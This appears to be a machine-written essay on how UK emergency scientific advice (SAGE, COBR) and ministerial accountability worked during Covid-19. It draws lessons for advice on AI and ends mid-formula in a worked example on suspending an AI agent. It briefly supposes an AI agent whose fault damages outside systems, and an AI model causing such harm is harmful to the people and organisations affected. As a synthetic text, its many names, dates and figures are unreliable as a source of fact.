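# Scientific advice in emergencies and who answers for the decision: lessons from Covid-19 for advice on AI

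## Who advises and who decides in a national emergency

In an emergency, scientific experts advise ministers who have to act on a fast-moving danger before anyone fully understands it. Since 2009, ministers in the United Kingdom have needed this advice for swine flu, volcanic ash, winter floods, a reservoir that threatened to burst and, for two years, Covid-19. The usual summary of the arrangement is "advisers advise, ministers decide". The experts give technical advice on what is happening, what is causing it, how likely the various outcomes are, and what each possible response would probably do. Ministers then make a political decision about what to do, weighing costs, risks and values as well as facts, and an elected minister answers for it.

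The British version of the arrangement is well documented. The UK government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024) describes how the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which the government convenes for scientific advice in a crisis, should work. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, Hallett (2025), the chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, examined how the system worked during the longest emergency it has faced. The two accounts do not always match.

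### COBR and the lead department

Local responders deal with most emergencies without central government, and can convene a local panel of scientific advisers. When an emergency is too big for them, one ministry takes charge as the lead government department. The government publishes a list of the risks the country faces and names the lead department for each, so that in principle the department has already written its plans and knows which scientists to consult.

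The lead department does not carry the whole responsibility, but it has to find out which other ministries the emergency affects and make sure each knows its part. Sometimes no department is the obvious choice to lead, for instance because the emergency hits several sectors equally. The Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of government that supports the prime minister, then advises on who should lead and coordinates the response itself until a department takes over. An AI incident that disrupted banks, hospitals and electricity supply at the same time could easily leave no obvious lead department.

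COBR, the central crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, handles the most severe or complex cases. The Prime Minister's Office decides whether to activate it, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the lead department. COBR meets at two levels. Officials gather the evidence and prepare advice, and ministers take collective decisions for the whole government, so the political decision belongs in COBR, at least formally.

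### SAGE and the chief advisers

SAGE serves COBR, and only COBR can activate it. It has no standing members. The Government Office for Science, which provides its secretariat, assembles a different group of experts from government, universities and industry for each emergency, and the group can change from one meeting to the next. Hallett recounts that during Covid-19 people attended either as participants, who were experts and debated the science, or as observers from departments, who listened and reported back to their organisations, speaking only to ask a question or clarify a point.

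SAGE normally meets only after COBR has, but the Government Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary SAGE" when a risk is growing but has not yet required COBR. This exception means scientists do not have to wait for politicians to notice a threat. The first Covid-19 meeting, on 22 January 2020, was precautionary. By then a team inside the Government Office for Science had been watching events in Wuhan for almost three weeks, according to the office's *Opening Statement on Behalf of the Government Office of Science*, given to the inquiry in 2023. SAGE's public list of its activations since 2009 has eleven entries, including three precautionary meetings (Zika in 2016, Ebola in 2018 and avian flu in 2024). The list omits the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, although the government's guidance includes it among the events for which SAGE met.

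The Government Chief Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and Cabinet on science and usually chairs SAGE. The adviser has the same rank as the civil servants who run departments and reports to the Cabinet Secretary, the head of the civil service. The Government Office for Science's *About us* lists Professor Dame Angela McLean as the current adviser. She succeeded Sir Patrick Vallance in 2023. Her office is administratively part of the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade but operates independently and works across all of government.

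No statute defines the limits of the government chief scientific adviser's job, and how much it involves depends a good deal on the person and the crisis. The Institute for Government's *Government chief scientific adviser* quotes Sir John Beddington, who held the post from 2008 to 2013, describing the adviser as "a conduit for advice rather than a single opinion". Sir David King did much more than that in the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, according to the same account. He met the prime minister at least once a day for six weeks and took the lead in explaining the government's response to the media.

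The Chief Medical Officer for England is the government's principal medical adviser and has a statutory role. In an emergency with a large public health element, the Chief Medical Officer may co-chair SAGE, as Professor Sir Chris Whitty did throughout Covid-19. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own chief medical officers, because health is devolved, and may set up their own scientific groups alongside SAGE.

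### From a subgroup to a minister

Suppose an epidemic is spreading and ministers want to know how closing schools would affect hospital admissions. COBR sends SAGE a commission, which is a formal request for advice on a stated question. SAGE is too large and too mixed to build a model in a meeting, so it gives the work to a subgroup. In 2020 that would have been SPI-M-O, a group of epidemic modellers who had advised the health department as SPI-M before SAGE absorbed them at its second meeting, on 28 January.

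The subgroup's chair organises the work and the modellers write a report. At least one of them also attends SAGE, explains the findings there, hears the discussion and takes any new tasks back to the others.

SAGE then reviews the report, as far as time allows, and considers it alongside knowledge from other disciplines. Behavioural scientists might point out, for example, that children who are not in school will still meet elsewhere. The group discusses the evidence and arrives at a view it can endorse. The Government Office for Science told the inquiry that SAGE's essential task was to distil the consensus at that moment into a useful form and to communicate its certainty and the limits of the evidence. The secretariat writes the minutes and the chair clears them for technical accuracy.

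SAGE may also send COBR its own papers, which the chair must clear as well. An option paper lists possible technical solutions with their pros and cons, or assesses options that others have proposed. A response scenario paper describes several ways the emergency might develop, with the likelihood and impact of each. SAGE wrote response scenario papers, or similar planning assumptions, for both swine flu and the volcanic ash cloud.

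The Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually speaks for SAGE at the ministerial meeting. Under the government's guidance, whoever does this should be able to explain the full range of SAGE's views, including those from outside their own field. So a pharmacologist, for example, may have to explain to the prime minister why two groups of modellers disagree.

Scientific advice is only one kind of advice that ministers receive in COBR. The Treasury, with other departments and outside experts, is responsible for the economic advice. Separate cells within COBR coordinate legal, logistical and intelligence advice, and a policy cell combines all of it into a single overview of the options. The minister therefore hears the modellers' estimate from the chief adviser in person and also sees it in the policy cell's overview, next to the cost of parents missing work and the legal power to shut a school.

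Stricter rules apply to intelligence. Only SAGE participants with the right security clearance may see it, and they must agree with the intelligence cell what they can share with the other participants. The Government Office for Science may also have to set up a separate subgroup of cleared experts whose conclusions are not published. These restrictions mean that fewer people can spot a mistake. After the Salisbury attack, they forced the chief adviser to rely on a smaller group.

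In the spring of 2020 the government stopped using the designed route, from SAGE to COBR. In mid-March it set up new bodies called Ministerial Implementation Groups. Vallance told the inquiry that until May scientific advice went directly into regular meetings in 10 Downing Street, but that it was "less clear" how it reached the new groups. In May two Cabinet committees and a Covid-19 taskforce replaced the groups. This made the structure simpler, and Vallance said the people in it gradually learned to ask better questions.

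Part of the problem was that SAGE had not been designed for such a long crisis. Before 2020 it had dealt with short, self-contained emergencies; for Covid-19 it met 105 times in about two years, and more than 350 scientists contributed. Hallett concluded that SAGE needs one clear reporting line from the start of a future emergency. This seems right, because ministers who hear the science second-hand, from a colleague who was at a different meeting, have no good way to separate what the scientists said from the colleague's interpretation.

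### Advisers advise, ministers decide

On its *About us* page, SAGE states that it does not make decisions or set policy, and that it advises only on scientific matters. Under the government's guidance, evidence should inform ministers' decisions but not dictate them, and it is good practice not to base a decision on a single strand of advice. Ministers are meant to add their own experience and judgement. Leaving decisions to ministers also serves a democratic purpose, because voters can remove a minister who closes schools but not an epidemiologist.

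The same person can both advise and decide. Professor Sir Michael McBride, Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer, gave medical advice during the pandemic and was also responsible for public health policy inside the Department of Health. His role grew to include parts of the operational response. McBride told the inquiry that he could appear to be wearing two hats, but maintained that his professional advice was independent. Hallett doubted that anyone could separate the roles in practice. Her first recommendation in the volume is that the department should make the post an independent advisory one, with no managerial responsibilities.

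The same rule governs advice on AI. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research body within the UK government. The Cabinet Office took over responsibility for it in July 2026 under the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. AISI tests leading AI systems before and after release, studies how people might misuse or lose control of them, and reports its findings to policymakers in Britain and allied countries. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. The institute describes its purpose as informing governments "so they can keep the public safe", which places it among the advisers. In an AI emergency, it could tell ministers what a system had done and might do next, and ministers would decide on the response. The table of advice providers in the government's 2024 guidance, which runs from flooding to animal health, has no entry for AI.

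The rule settles who decides, but it helps much less with three other matters. Most disputes about Covid-19 advice concern one of them.

Advisers can do a great deal to shape a decision they don't make, by choosing which options to model, which harms to count and over what period. The government's guidance allows SAGE to suggest its own solutions as well as assess other people's, and asks it to outline the costs of those solutions, even though economic advice belongs to the Treasury. Letting SAGE suggest solutions makes sense, since ministers can hardly be expected to think up the technical options themselves. But if advisers leave out an option, ministers never decide on it, and nobody outside the meeting will know it was missing.

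By the convention of ministerial responsibility, ministers answer to Parliament for their own decisions and their department's. In an emergency, however, ministers often decide collectively, the lead department shares its responsibility with others, and SAGE is accountable to COBR, not to Parliament. During Covid-19, what the public could see made it even harder to tell who was responsible. The Government Office for Science pointed out to the inquiry that the minutes of every SAGE meeting are now public, along with many of its papers, and that no other advice to decision-makers has been published to the same extent. People could read what the scientists had told ministers but not what the Treasury had told them. Ministers also said that they were "following the science", so it was natural to suppose that the scientists had decided.

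Uncertainty can be lost as scientific advice passes up to ministers. SAGE and the Government Office for Science both describe SAGE's product as a consensus view, but the guidance also asks SAGE to tell decision-makers how many of its experts agree, where the others differ and why, how confident the group is, and what limits that confidence. A group can do both, but it takes deliberate effort at every handover, because the advice may be shortened each time. The modellers' range of estimates becomes a paragraph in SAGE's minutes, then a few sentences from the chief adviser, then perhaps one line in the policy cell's overview. If anyone leaves out the range, the minister sees a single figure and has no reason to ask how wide the range was.

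## What "following the science" did to responsibility during Covid-19

Between January and July 2020 the British government tried to contain Covid-19, then tried to slow it, then closed most of the country, and later began to reopen it. For much of that time ministers explained their policy by saying they were "following the science". SAGE kept dated minutes and ministers announced their decisions at press conferences, so anyone can now compare ministers' claims with the scientific advice at the time.

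*SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021) examines how long ministers took to act on what SAGE had told them. Evans, a sociologist at Cardiff University, read the minutes and papers of the 18 meetings SAGE held between 22 January and 23 March, along with transcripts of ten government press conferences and briefings. He interviewed nobody, partly because SAGE's members were busy with the second wave. He argues that this makes his estimate of the delay cautious, since ministers may have heard things informally before they appeared in the minutes.

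### The plan to slow the spread

SAGE first met on 22 January. For the next six weeks ministers kept to one approach of finding cases, isolating them, tracing their contacts and preparing for worse. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, did not chair COBR until 2 March, according to The Doctor, the magazine of the British Medical Association, and neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February half-term holiday. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* quotes Hallett's finding that all four UK governments were nonetheless aware of a "reasonable worst case" (the most severe outcome that planners still think plausible) in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus.

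At his first press conference on the virus, on 3 March, Johnson set out a plan to contain it, then delay its spread, then mitigate its effects. Delay meant slowing the epidemic rather than stopping it, so that the peak would be lower and come later, when hospitals would have more free beds. On 10 March, SAGE thought that the UK had perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 cases and was 10 to 14 weeks from the peak if nobody did anything. On 12 March ministers moved from containing to delaying, and asked anyone with a new cough or a fever to stay at home for seven days. The BBC, summarising Hallett's criticism of the advisers, reported that containment had already failed by then, that the experts had not advised a change of course, and that Whitty had not wanted the UK to be the first to abandon containment.

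SAGE revised its assessment the next day. The modellers' data were five to seven days old, which meant the country had more cases than SAGE had thought and was further up the epidemic curve. Evans treats 13 March as a turning point, when SAGE told ministers there were no scientific grounds to delay social distancing.

According to the minute, SAGE was considering two measures: isolating whole households, and keeping older and vulnerable people away from others. It saw no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay either, and expected only minor gains from acting early. Its participants also agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak later. A minister who read this on the Friday evening could reasonably have concluded that a few days either way did not matter much.

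### From advice to lockdown in a week

Over the weekend of 14 and 15 March, officials in Downing Street concluded that the existing plan would overwhelm the hospitals. On Monday 16 March, SAGE advised further social distancing as soon as possible. The same day, modellers at Imperial College London published a report showing that the health service could not cope unless the government tried to suppress the epidemic rather than slow it. That evening Johnson asked people to stop all non-essential contact and travel, to work from home if they could and to avoid pubs, but this advice was not legally binding.

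Firmer measures followed within days. SAGE supported closing schools on 18 March and ministers announced the closure that day. Pubs and restaurants shut on 20 March. On 23 March Johnson told everyone to stay at home except for basic shopping, one form of exercise a day, medical or caring needs, and work they could not do from home.

In that last week, ministers acted within days of the advice and sometimes within hours. Most of the lost time came earlier, partly because SAGE underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. On 16 March it thought that cases might be doubling every five to six days, which would mean that a week's delay multiplied infections by between two and three. A week later it put the doubling time for intensive care patients at three to four days, which multiplies them by between three and five in a week. The death count was also too low. The figures Evans uses to represent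 what people knew at the time show 359 deaths by 23 March, but by November 2020 the government's website gave 939 for the same date.

### What a week's delay cost

The best-known estimate of how many lives an earlier lockdown would have saved is in Hallett's report. She wrote in the executive summary that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have cut deaths in England's first wave, up to 1 July, by 48%, or approximately 23,000. The percentage came from evidence by Professor Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and from a paper by Knock and colleagues. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* notes that the paper's modelling dates from 2021. The Inquiry calculated the number of lives itself by subtracting the deaths the model predicted for an earlier lockdown from the actual deaths. Together the two figures imply about 48,000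 actual deaths and about 25,000 had the lockdown come earlier.

The Office for Statistics Regulation objected to this passage in February 2026. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, it said the summary overstated the certainty of the result by writing that modelling "has established" the reduction, when the result depends on the model's assumptions. It also said the summary misdescribed the modelling by crediting the whole saving to the earlier lockdown. Ferguson confirmed to the regulator that the modellers had started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier than they really began, on 9 March and 16 March respectively. If ministers had ordered a lockdown on 16 March without a week of voluntary measures before it, the saving would presumably have been smaller, though neither the regulator nor the Inquiry estimated by how much.

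Connah (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, replied as the Inquiry's secretary. He accepted that "established" was too definitive. He pointed out that the main body of the report says it is "estimated" that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect, and that the stronger wording appeared when the Inquiry condensed 800 pages into a short summary. He also noted that Knock and colleagues had not made clear in their paper that the voluntary measures moved too. He stood by the finding that locking down a week earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, which he said rested on all the evidence and not on one model, and the regulator had not asked him to withdraw it. It is a little awkward that an inquiry into how governments used scientific advice lost the uncertainty in its own most quoted number while summarising its report, which is where uncertainty is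 usually lost.

Other critics reject the number altogether. Writing for UnHerd (2025), the economist David Paton cited a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average, and called it "simply not credible" that one extra week could have halved them. Both figures could be roughly right, because the 3% is an average effect of lockdowns across many countries, while the 48% is an estimate for one country when infections were multiplying several times over each week. The 48% also includes the effect of the voluntary measures. The study Paton cites from *Health Economics* is harder to answer. It found that countries that locked down earlier did not have lower excess deaths. Such comparisons are difficult to interpret, because governments tend to lock down when their own outbreak looks worst, but the finding is a reason not to rely on a single model. *Covid inquiry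 under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports a similar complaint from Professors Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. They are right about the wording of the summary, though "speculative" goes further than anything the regulator said.

Hallett thought that if restrictions had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary, so the estimate is not an argument for lockdowns. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh University who advised the UK and Scottish governments, thinks the lockdown was a mistake. He makes much the same point in allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*, saying that action in February could have been less drastic than action in late March.

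### Half of all press conferences

Ministers had to account for these decisions nearly every day. Hallett found the claim to be "following the science" in 15 of the 30 government press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. The count begins the day after the advisory measures, so it leaves out the previous fortnight, when the government was explaining why it was not doing more. Evans covers that fortnight and observes that ministers used the phrase to explain the policies they chose and to justify holding back from others.

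One of Hallett's two criticisms of the phrase "following the science" was that it implied that decisions rested on science alone. The Inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), links this to the obscurity of the government's economic and social advice. According to the Inquiry, the "misleading impression" may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some of the scientists received.

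Her other criticism is that the phrase made scientists sound unanimous. They disagreed in March 2020, when hundreds of behavioural scientists signed an open letter disputing one of the government's reasons for waiting. Woolhouse, who was pressing for urgent action at the time, later told the Inquiry that the lockdown was "disproportionate, unsustainable and not as effective as was being claimed", according to Simmons in *The Covid inquiry asked the wrong questions of Neil Ferguson*. A minister who says "the science" has picked a side in such disagreements, or has let the chair of a committee pick one, and listeners cannot tell who chose. In the spring of 2020 they could not check, because SAGE's minutes were still secret.

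The phrase "following the science" was not necessarily cynical. Evans allows that deference to science could look like progress after years of worry about "post-truth" politics. Whitty told the Inquiry that he and Vallance at first took the phrase as a sign that the government thought science was important. They soon saw it as "a millstone" round their necks, and he did not think it had helped the government either.

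### Ministers using advisers as cover

Whether ministers were hiding behind SAGE depends on the advice it gave them. If that advice was confident and specific, ministers could honestly say that they had followed it. Evans thinks it was neither, and that ministers were in a position to know this. Two papers from 2020, by Saltelli and colleagues and by Pearce, had suggested that the scientists failed to communicate the limits of their knowledge. Evans disagrees. He finds that much of what policymakers needed to know about those limits was available to them, and concludes that the failure was primarily political. The government had to choose how to act on uncertain evidence, and then described its choice as if it followed directly from the evidence.

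*Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19 (2022)*, an article in *Contemporary Social Science*, goes further and argues that the government did not take adequate account of the scientific evidence at critical times. If so, the slogan "following the science" was false as well as evasive. That charge fits September 2020, when ministers rejected SAGE's advice for a short lockdown, much better than mid-March.

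Evans's explanation of the delay doesn't entirely support the way he allocates blame. He borrows an idea from Trevor Pinch, a sociologist who studied how physicists detect neutrinos, particles that stream out of the sun. From the same instrument reading, a physicist could report that a detector contained a radioactive form of argon, or that neutrinos from the sun had reached it. The report about neutrinos matters much more, but the physicist has to defend many more assumptions to make it. In an epidemic, a count of confirmed cases is like the argon report. Ministers need to know whether the hospitals will fill up, and nobody can show that to the usual scientific standard until it has nearly happened. Evans argues that SAGE and the government both held out for something close to that standard, and that this made early action impossible because the data could not have arrived in time. His remedy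 is to give expert judgement more weight when the data are thin. But if SAGE also demanded too much evidence, the scientists were responsible for some of the delay, even if ministers had the duty to act despite the uncertainty.

### Advisers guessing what politics would allow

The scientists also made some political judgements without saying so, and perhaps without noticing. China had shut down Wuhan in January 2020, so everyone on SAGE knew that a lockdown was physically possible. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine who took part in SAGE, told Reuters that April why British modellers had been slow to study one. He said they had looked at milder measures because no one thought shutting the country down would be politically acceptable, and a lockdown did not seem to be on the agenda.

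The modellers' guess about whether the British public and Parliament would accept a lockdown matters as much as ministers' use of the slogan. Politicians should have made that judgement. By assuming the answer was no, the modellers removed the option before any minister had considered it, and ministers who then followed the science were partly following a guess about what they themselves would accept. Nobody had weighed up an early lockdown and rejected it, so no one could be held responsible for that choice.

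The modellers were only partly at fault. openDemocracy reported evidence to the Inquiry that the government seemed to be making up its strategy "on the hoof" in February and March 2020, and that the modellers were unclear about what the plan would be. The Cabinet Office began sending people to the modelling group's meetings only in January 2021. Professor Matt Keeling, another modeller, said that good dialogue between scientists and policymakers first began around the same time. Woolhouse also blamed the government for what it had failed to ask. When ministers won't say which options they would consider, modellers have to guess, and they will probably guess that the future will look like the recent past.

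At a press conference on 9 March, Whitty warned that if the government brought in restrictions too early, people would tire of them and struggle to keep them up when they mattered most. This idea, called "behavioural fatigue", sounded like a finding from psychology, but the open letter from the behavioural scientists asked what the evidence for it was. *Government delayed lockdown over fears of 'behavioural fatigue'* (Wood, 2020) quotes Professor Robert West, a member of SPI-B, SAGE's behavioural science subgroup, as saying that the concept "doesn't exist" in the field.

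If the government's behavioural scientists did not supply the idea, someone else did, and Hallett could not identify who. SPI-B was one of several groups advising on behaviour, since the Cabinet Office and 10 Downing Street had their own behavioural and communications teams. Hallett found that this led to a fragmented approach, in which the government made too little use of SPI-B and nobody was accountable for advice such as the claim about fatigue. So responsibility can become unclear among advisers too, even before ministers say they are following the science.

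It is less clear how much this argument against acting early affected the government's decisions. Pagel, in *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, agrees that the government had no good evidence for it, but notes that SAGE recommended lockdown measures only a few days, or at most a week, before 23 March. The argument cannot have delayed a lockdown that the main advisory body had not yet recommended, but it may have delayed the milder measures or made it easier for everyone not to ask for a lockdown.

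### Whether ministers were simply badly advised

Pagel's point leads to the best defence of the ministers, which is that the early advice was wrong and they followed it in good faith. Much evidence supports this. SAGE underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and, as late as 13 March, did not think that a few days mattered much. Jeremy Farrar then sat on SAGE and ran the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. In a book, pages of which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has published as evidence, he wrote that Whitty initially "wanted to be much more cautious, to wait and weigh everything before taking action". Farrar replied that in an epidemic anyone who waits to know everything is too late.

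Britain had faced something similar with BSE, or "mad cow disease", in the 1980s and 1990s. Evans recalls that early scientific advice played down the danger and ministers acted slowly and reluctantly. A minister with no scientific training is poorly placed to overrule their two most senior advisers when both agree, and most people would be alarmed by a minister who did so routinely.

This defence is strong for the first half of March but weak for February. Ministers had a reasonable worst case with 80% of the population infected, and that advice was not mistaken. They did not need a better model to ask what the government would do if it came true, or how long they could safely wait before finding out. Hallett held both sides at fault for the period as a whole, but she did not accept necessity as an excuse for the governments. In the *Module 2 Report*, she found that by 23 March they "had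 no choice" but to lock down, and that their own acts and omissions had put them in that position.

Even where the defence succeeds, it does not justify the phrase "following the science". "Our advisers told us this, we believed them, and we decided to wait" is a good account of what happened in early March. It states both the advice and the decision, so if the advice turns out to be wrong, the public can see where the mistake was made.

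### Reopening in England, Scotland and Wales

Ministers changed their language when they lifted the restrictions. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* criticises the government for entering lockdown without an exit strategy. On 16 April 2020 the government announced five tests for easing the rules, covering health service capacity, deaths, the infection rate, supplies of Covid tests and protective equipment, and the risk of a second peak. None of the five covered schools, jobs or loneliness, though ministers were certainly thinking about all three.

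A week later, the Scottish and Welsh governments published their own documents, which set out more of the trade-off. The Scottish framework of 23 April sorted the damage into four harms: illness and death from the virus, harm to health from other causes, harm to society, and harm to the economy. The Welsh framework of 24 April listed questions to ask about each possible change, including whether it would help the economy, improve people's wellbeing and promote equality. Ministers in both governments also said that science guided them, but both documents showed that it was one consideration among several, so a reader could ask a minister how they had weighed it against the others.

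The Scottish government had another reason to be careful about claiming to follow the science. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that SAGE's early advice was not sufficiently tailored to Scotland and that Scottish ministers could not question SAGE's participants directly. She had a separate Scottish advisory group set up to interpret the advice. Wales had its own Technical Advisory Group to support decisions "by Welsh Ministers". According to the inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the devolved governments relied too much on London to lead in the early months. The separate advisory arrangements made little difference then, but more by the summer.

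In London, too, ministers had begun to take responsibility for the decisions. In mid-June the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, said that whether to relax the two-metre distancing rule was ultimately for ministers to decide because they were elected, and that people should hold them responsible for it. Johnson then relaxed the rule in England and reopened pubs, restaurants and hairdressers on 4 July. The day before, Whitty told a press conference that nobody believed this step was risk-free. Whatever one thinks of the decision, scientific advice is supposed to work this way, with scientists describing the risk and politicians publicly taking responsibility for accepting it.

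Scotland did not let pubs serve customers indoors until 15 July, and Wales waited until 3 August. Different infection rates partly explain the gap. But all three governments had access to SAGE's advice, and much of the month between the English and Welsh dates was due to differences in how much risk each government would accept to open pubs.

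## Which parts of a crisis decision are technical and which are political

When Whitty said that reopening the pubs carried a risk and Johnson reopened them anyway, the technical advice was easy to tell from the political decision. Technical and political judgments are harder to separate within the advice itself. An engineer who calls a system "safe" has decided how much doubt to tolerate, and philosophers have argued for decades over whether that decision is part of science.

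The German sociologist Max Weber made the classic case for separating technical questions from political ones. He argued that an empirical science can tell people what they are able to do and what they would have to give up to do it, but not what they ought to want. The corresponding rule for scientists, which philosophers now call the value-free ideal, is that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, gives two reasons for this rule. The first is that elected institutions should set a democracy's goals, and experts who mix their own values into their findings end up setting some of those goals themselves. The second, which he takes from Weber, is that people cannot run their own lives if the findings they rely on depend on someone else's moral values.

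The ideal of value-free science allows scientists to use their values in choosing what to study. Its defenders say this choice does not violate the ideal because it happens before the science starts. That defence may work in philosophy, but ministers should still care about the choice, because they may never hear of an option, such as an early lockdown, if nobody chose to study it.

### How sure is sure enough

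Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, based his case against the ideal of value-free science on value judgements inside the scientific method, because he thought the choice of problem was too weak a ground. He argued that scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist should want much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than a factory inspector needs before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

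Statistical conventions do not remove the problem. When no effect exists, a scientist who uses the common 5% significance level will still mistake chance for a real effect about one time in twenty. The data do not determine whether the level should be 5% or 1%. Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had asked them the question that way.

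Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. It matters morally whenever one error would do more harm than the other. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas recalls that several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s had already noticed that values play a part in justifying findings, and she has since helped revive the argument. Her best-known example is dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. If scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins are highly carcinogenic, regulators will shut down useful industries, and if scientists wrongly conclude the opposite, the public will go on breathing and eating them. To reach either conclusion, scientists must choose how to read ambiguous data and whether to assume that a small enough dose is harmless. Each choice makes one of the errors more likely. Douglas thinks it would be irresponsible for scientists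 to ignore such serious consequences when making these choices.

This argument holds for any adviser who gives ministers a plain yes or no. If AISI told ministers that a system was safe, it would have weighed the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed danger, even if no one there realised it.

### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed with most of this but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should instead say how probable each one is and let whoever has to act decide whether that is probable enough.

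His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The test results give both the same probability that the batch is clean, but the doctor should demand more certainty. If the scientist simply declares the vaccine acceptable or unacceptable, the verdict will be wrong for one of them, and applying the stricter standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. The scientist can serve both by reporting the probability that the batch is clean. Governments face much the same problem, since the Treasury, a hospital and an allied country might all read one AISI assessment and each lose something different if it is mistaken.

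Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that saying the probability is 4% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 4%, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the strongest against his own view and conceded that such difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how to get from evidence to a probability.

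Betz thinks scientists can avoid value judgments by claiming less. Instead of a single probability, they can give a range, run several models and report all the results, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. If a claim is still uncertain, they can weaken it again until it is as secure as the statement that plutonium is toxic. He bases this on the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its report authors. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge. At the lowest, authors may report only that they understand a process poorly. At higher levels they can say whether a quantity will rise or fall, then give its order of magnitude, a range, a likelihood and finally a full probability distribution.

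Douglas had objected to this strategy in a 2009 book, which Betz quotes. She argues that someone still has to decide that the statement of uncertainty is accurate enough, and that "the judgment that some uncertainty is not important is always a moral judgment". Betz replies that she underestimates how far scientists can qualify what they say. He gives the example of a full admission of ignorance, which is hardly ever mistaken.

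Betz is right that advisers can always find something safe to say, but the safest statements are often useless. "It is possible that this AI agent will attack a hospital" is true whether the chance is one in a million or nine in ten, and a minister needs to know which. When advisers narrow the range to make it useful, they again risk being wrong. They also have to fit their findings into whatever form the government uses. If the form offers only "medium" and "high" and the evidence falls between them, the adviser must pick one, and should ask which mistake would be worse. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a reply to Betz, argues that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concludes that practical reasons of this sort make value judgements unavoidable for advisers.

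Jeffrey and Betz leave scientists with some value judgement, but a much smaller one. An adviser who says "between 3% and 8%" has judged only where the range should end, while one who says "we have no convincing evidence of a fault" has made the minister's decision. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states the value-free ideal as an aim, asking scientists to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". The arguments from inductive risk do little to weaken that version of the ideal.

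### Science and policy shaping each other

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, doubts that technical and political work can be separated at all. She argues that science and policy continuously shape each other. Evans, summarising this research tradition, notes that its case studies have repeatedly found advisers judging which risks are acceptable, which evidence is reliable and which outcomes are desirable. The best examples are regulators that commission research, evaluate it and then write the rules, because the same people are involved throughout.

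In the early weeks of Covid-19, modellers and politicians each took their idea of the options from the other, so it would be wrong to describe the scientists as only supplying facts and the politicians as only making decisions.

Technical and political work can be different activities even if they constantly mix. Evans points out that if technical work were always political, it would make no sense to ask for science to inform politics, which even severe critics of expert committees ask for. In 2002 he and Harry Collins proposed distinguishing two "phases" by what people are trying to do. In the technical phase they should act by the standards of science, and in the political phase by democratic principles. The technical phase need not be free of values or come first, and one person can move between the two in a single meeting. Anyone with relevant experience can contribute to the technical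 phase, not only scientists. Jasanoff and others took the proposal as a return to the old split between facts and values, or as support for rule by experts, but Evans says it is neither.

This distinction is useful mainly because it gives people grounds for complaint. A modeller who leaves a lockdown out of the options because voters would hate it has broken the standards of the technical phase, even if every number in the paper is correct, and so has a minister who asks for a lower estimate. Without the distinction, it is hard to say what either has done wrong. The distinction helps less when people unknowingly build a value judgement into a number. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, suggests that advisers should state social values as separate premises, which they need not hold themselves, and prepare several sets of policies to suit different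 goals. To do that with a number, the adviser has to separate the value judgements in it from the evidence.

### A threshold for suspending an AI agent

In an invented case, a company has deployed an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, to customers across the country. AISI finds signs of a fault that may lead the agent to damage outside systems (computers that belong to neither the company nor its customers). Ministers can have the agent suspended. The probability that the fault is real is p. The other quantities are as follows.

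- C, the cost of suspension, is £200 million, and the country pays it whether or not the fault is real.
- L, the harm if the fault is real and nobody acts, is £5 billion.
- e, the share of that harm which suspension now would avert, is 0.8.

To compare the choices, multiply the cost of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. This gives the expected cost of each choice:

Do nothing: p × L

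Suspend now: C + p × (1 − e) × L

Suspending now is cheaper when C + p × (1 − e) × L is less than p × L. Taking p × (1 − e) × L from both sides leaves a simple rule:

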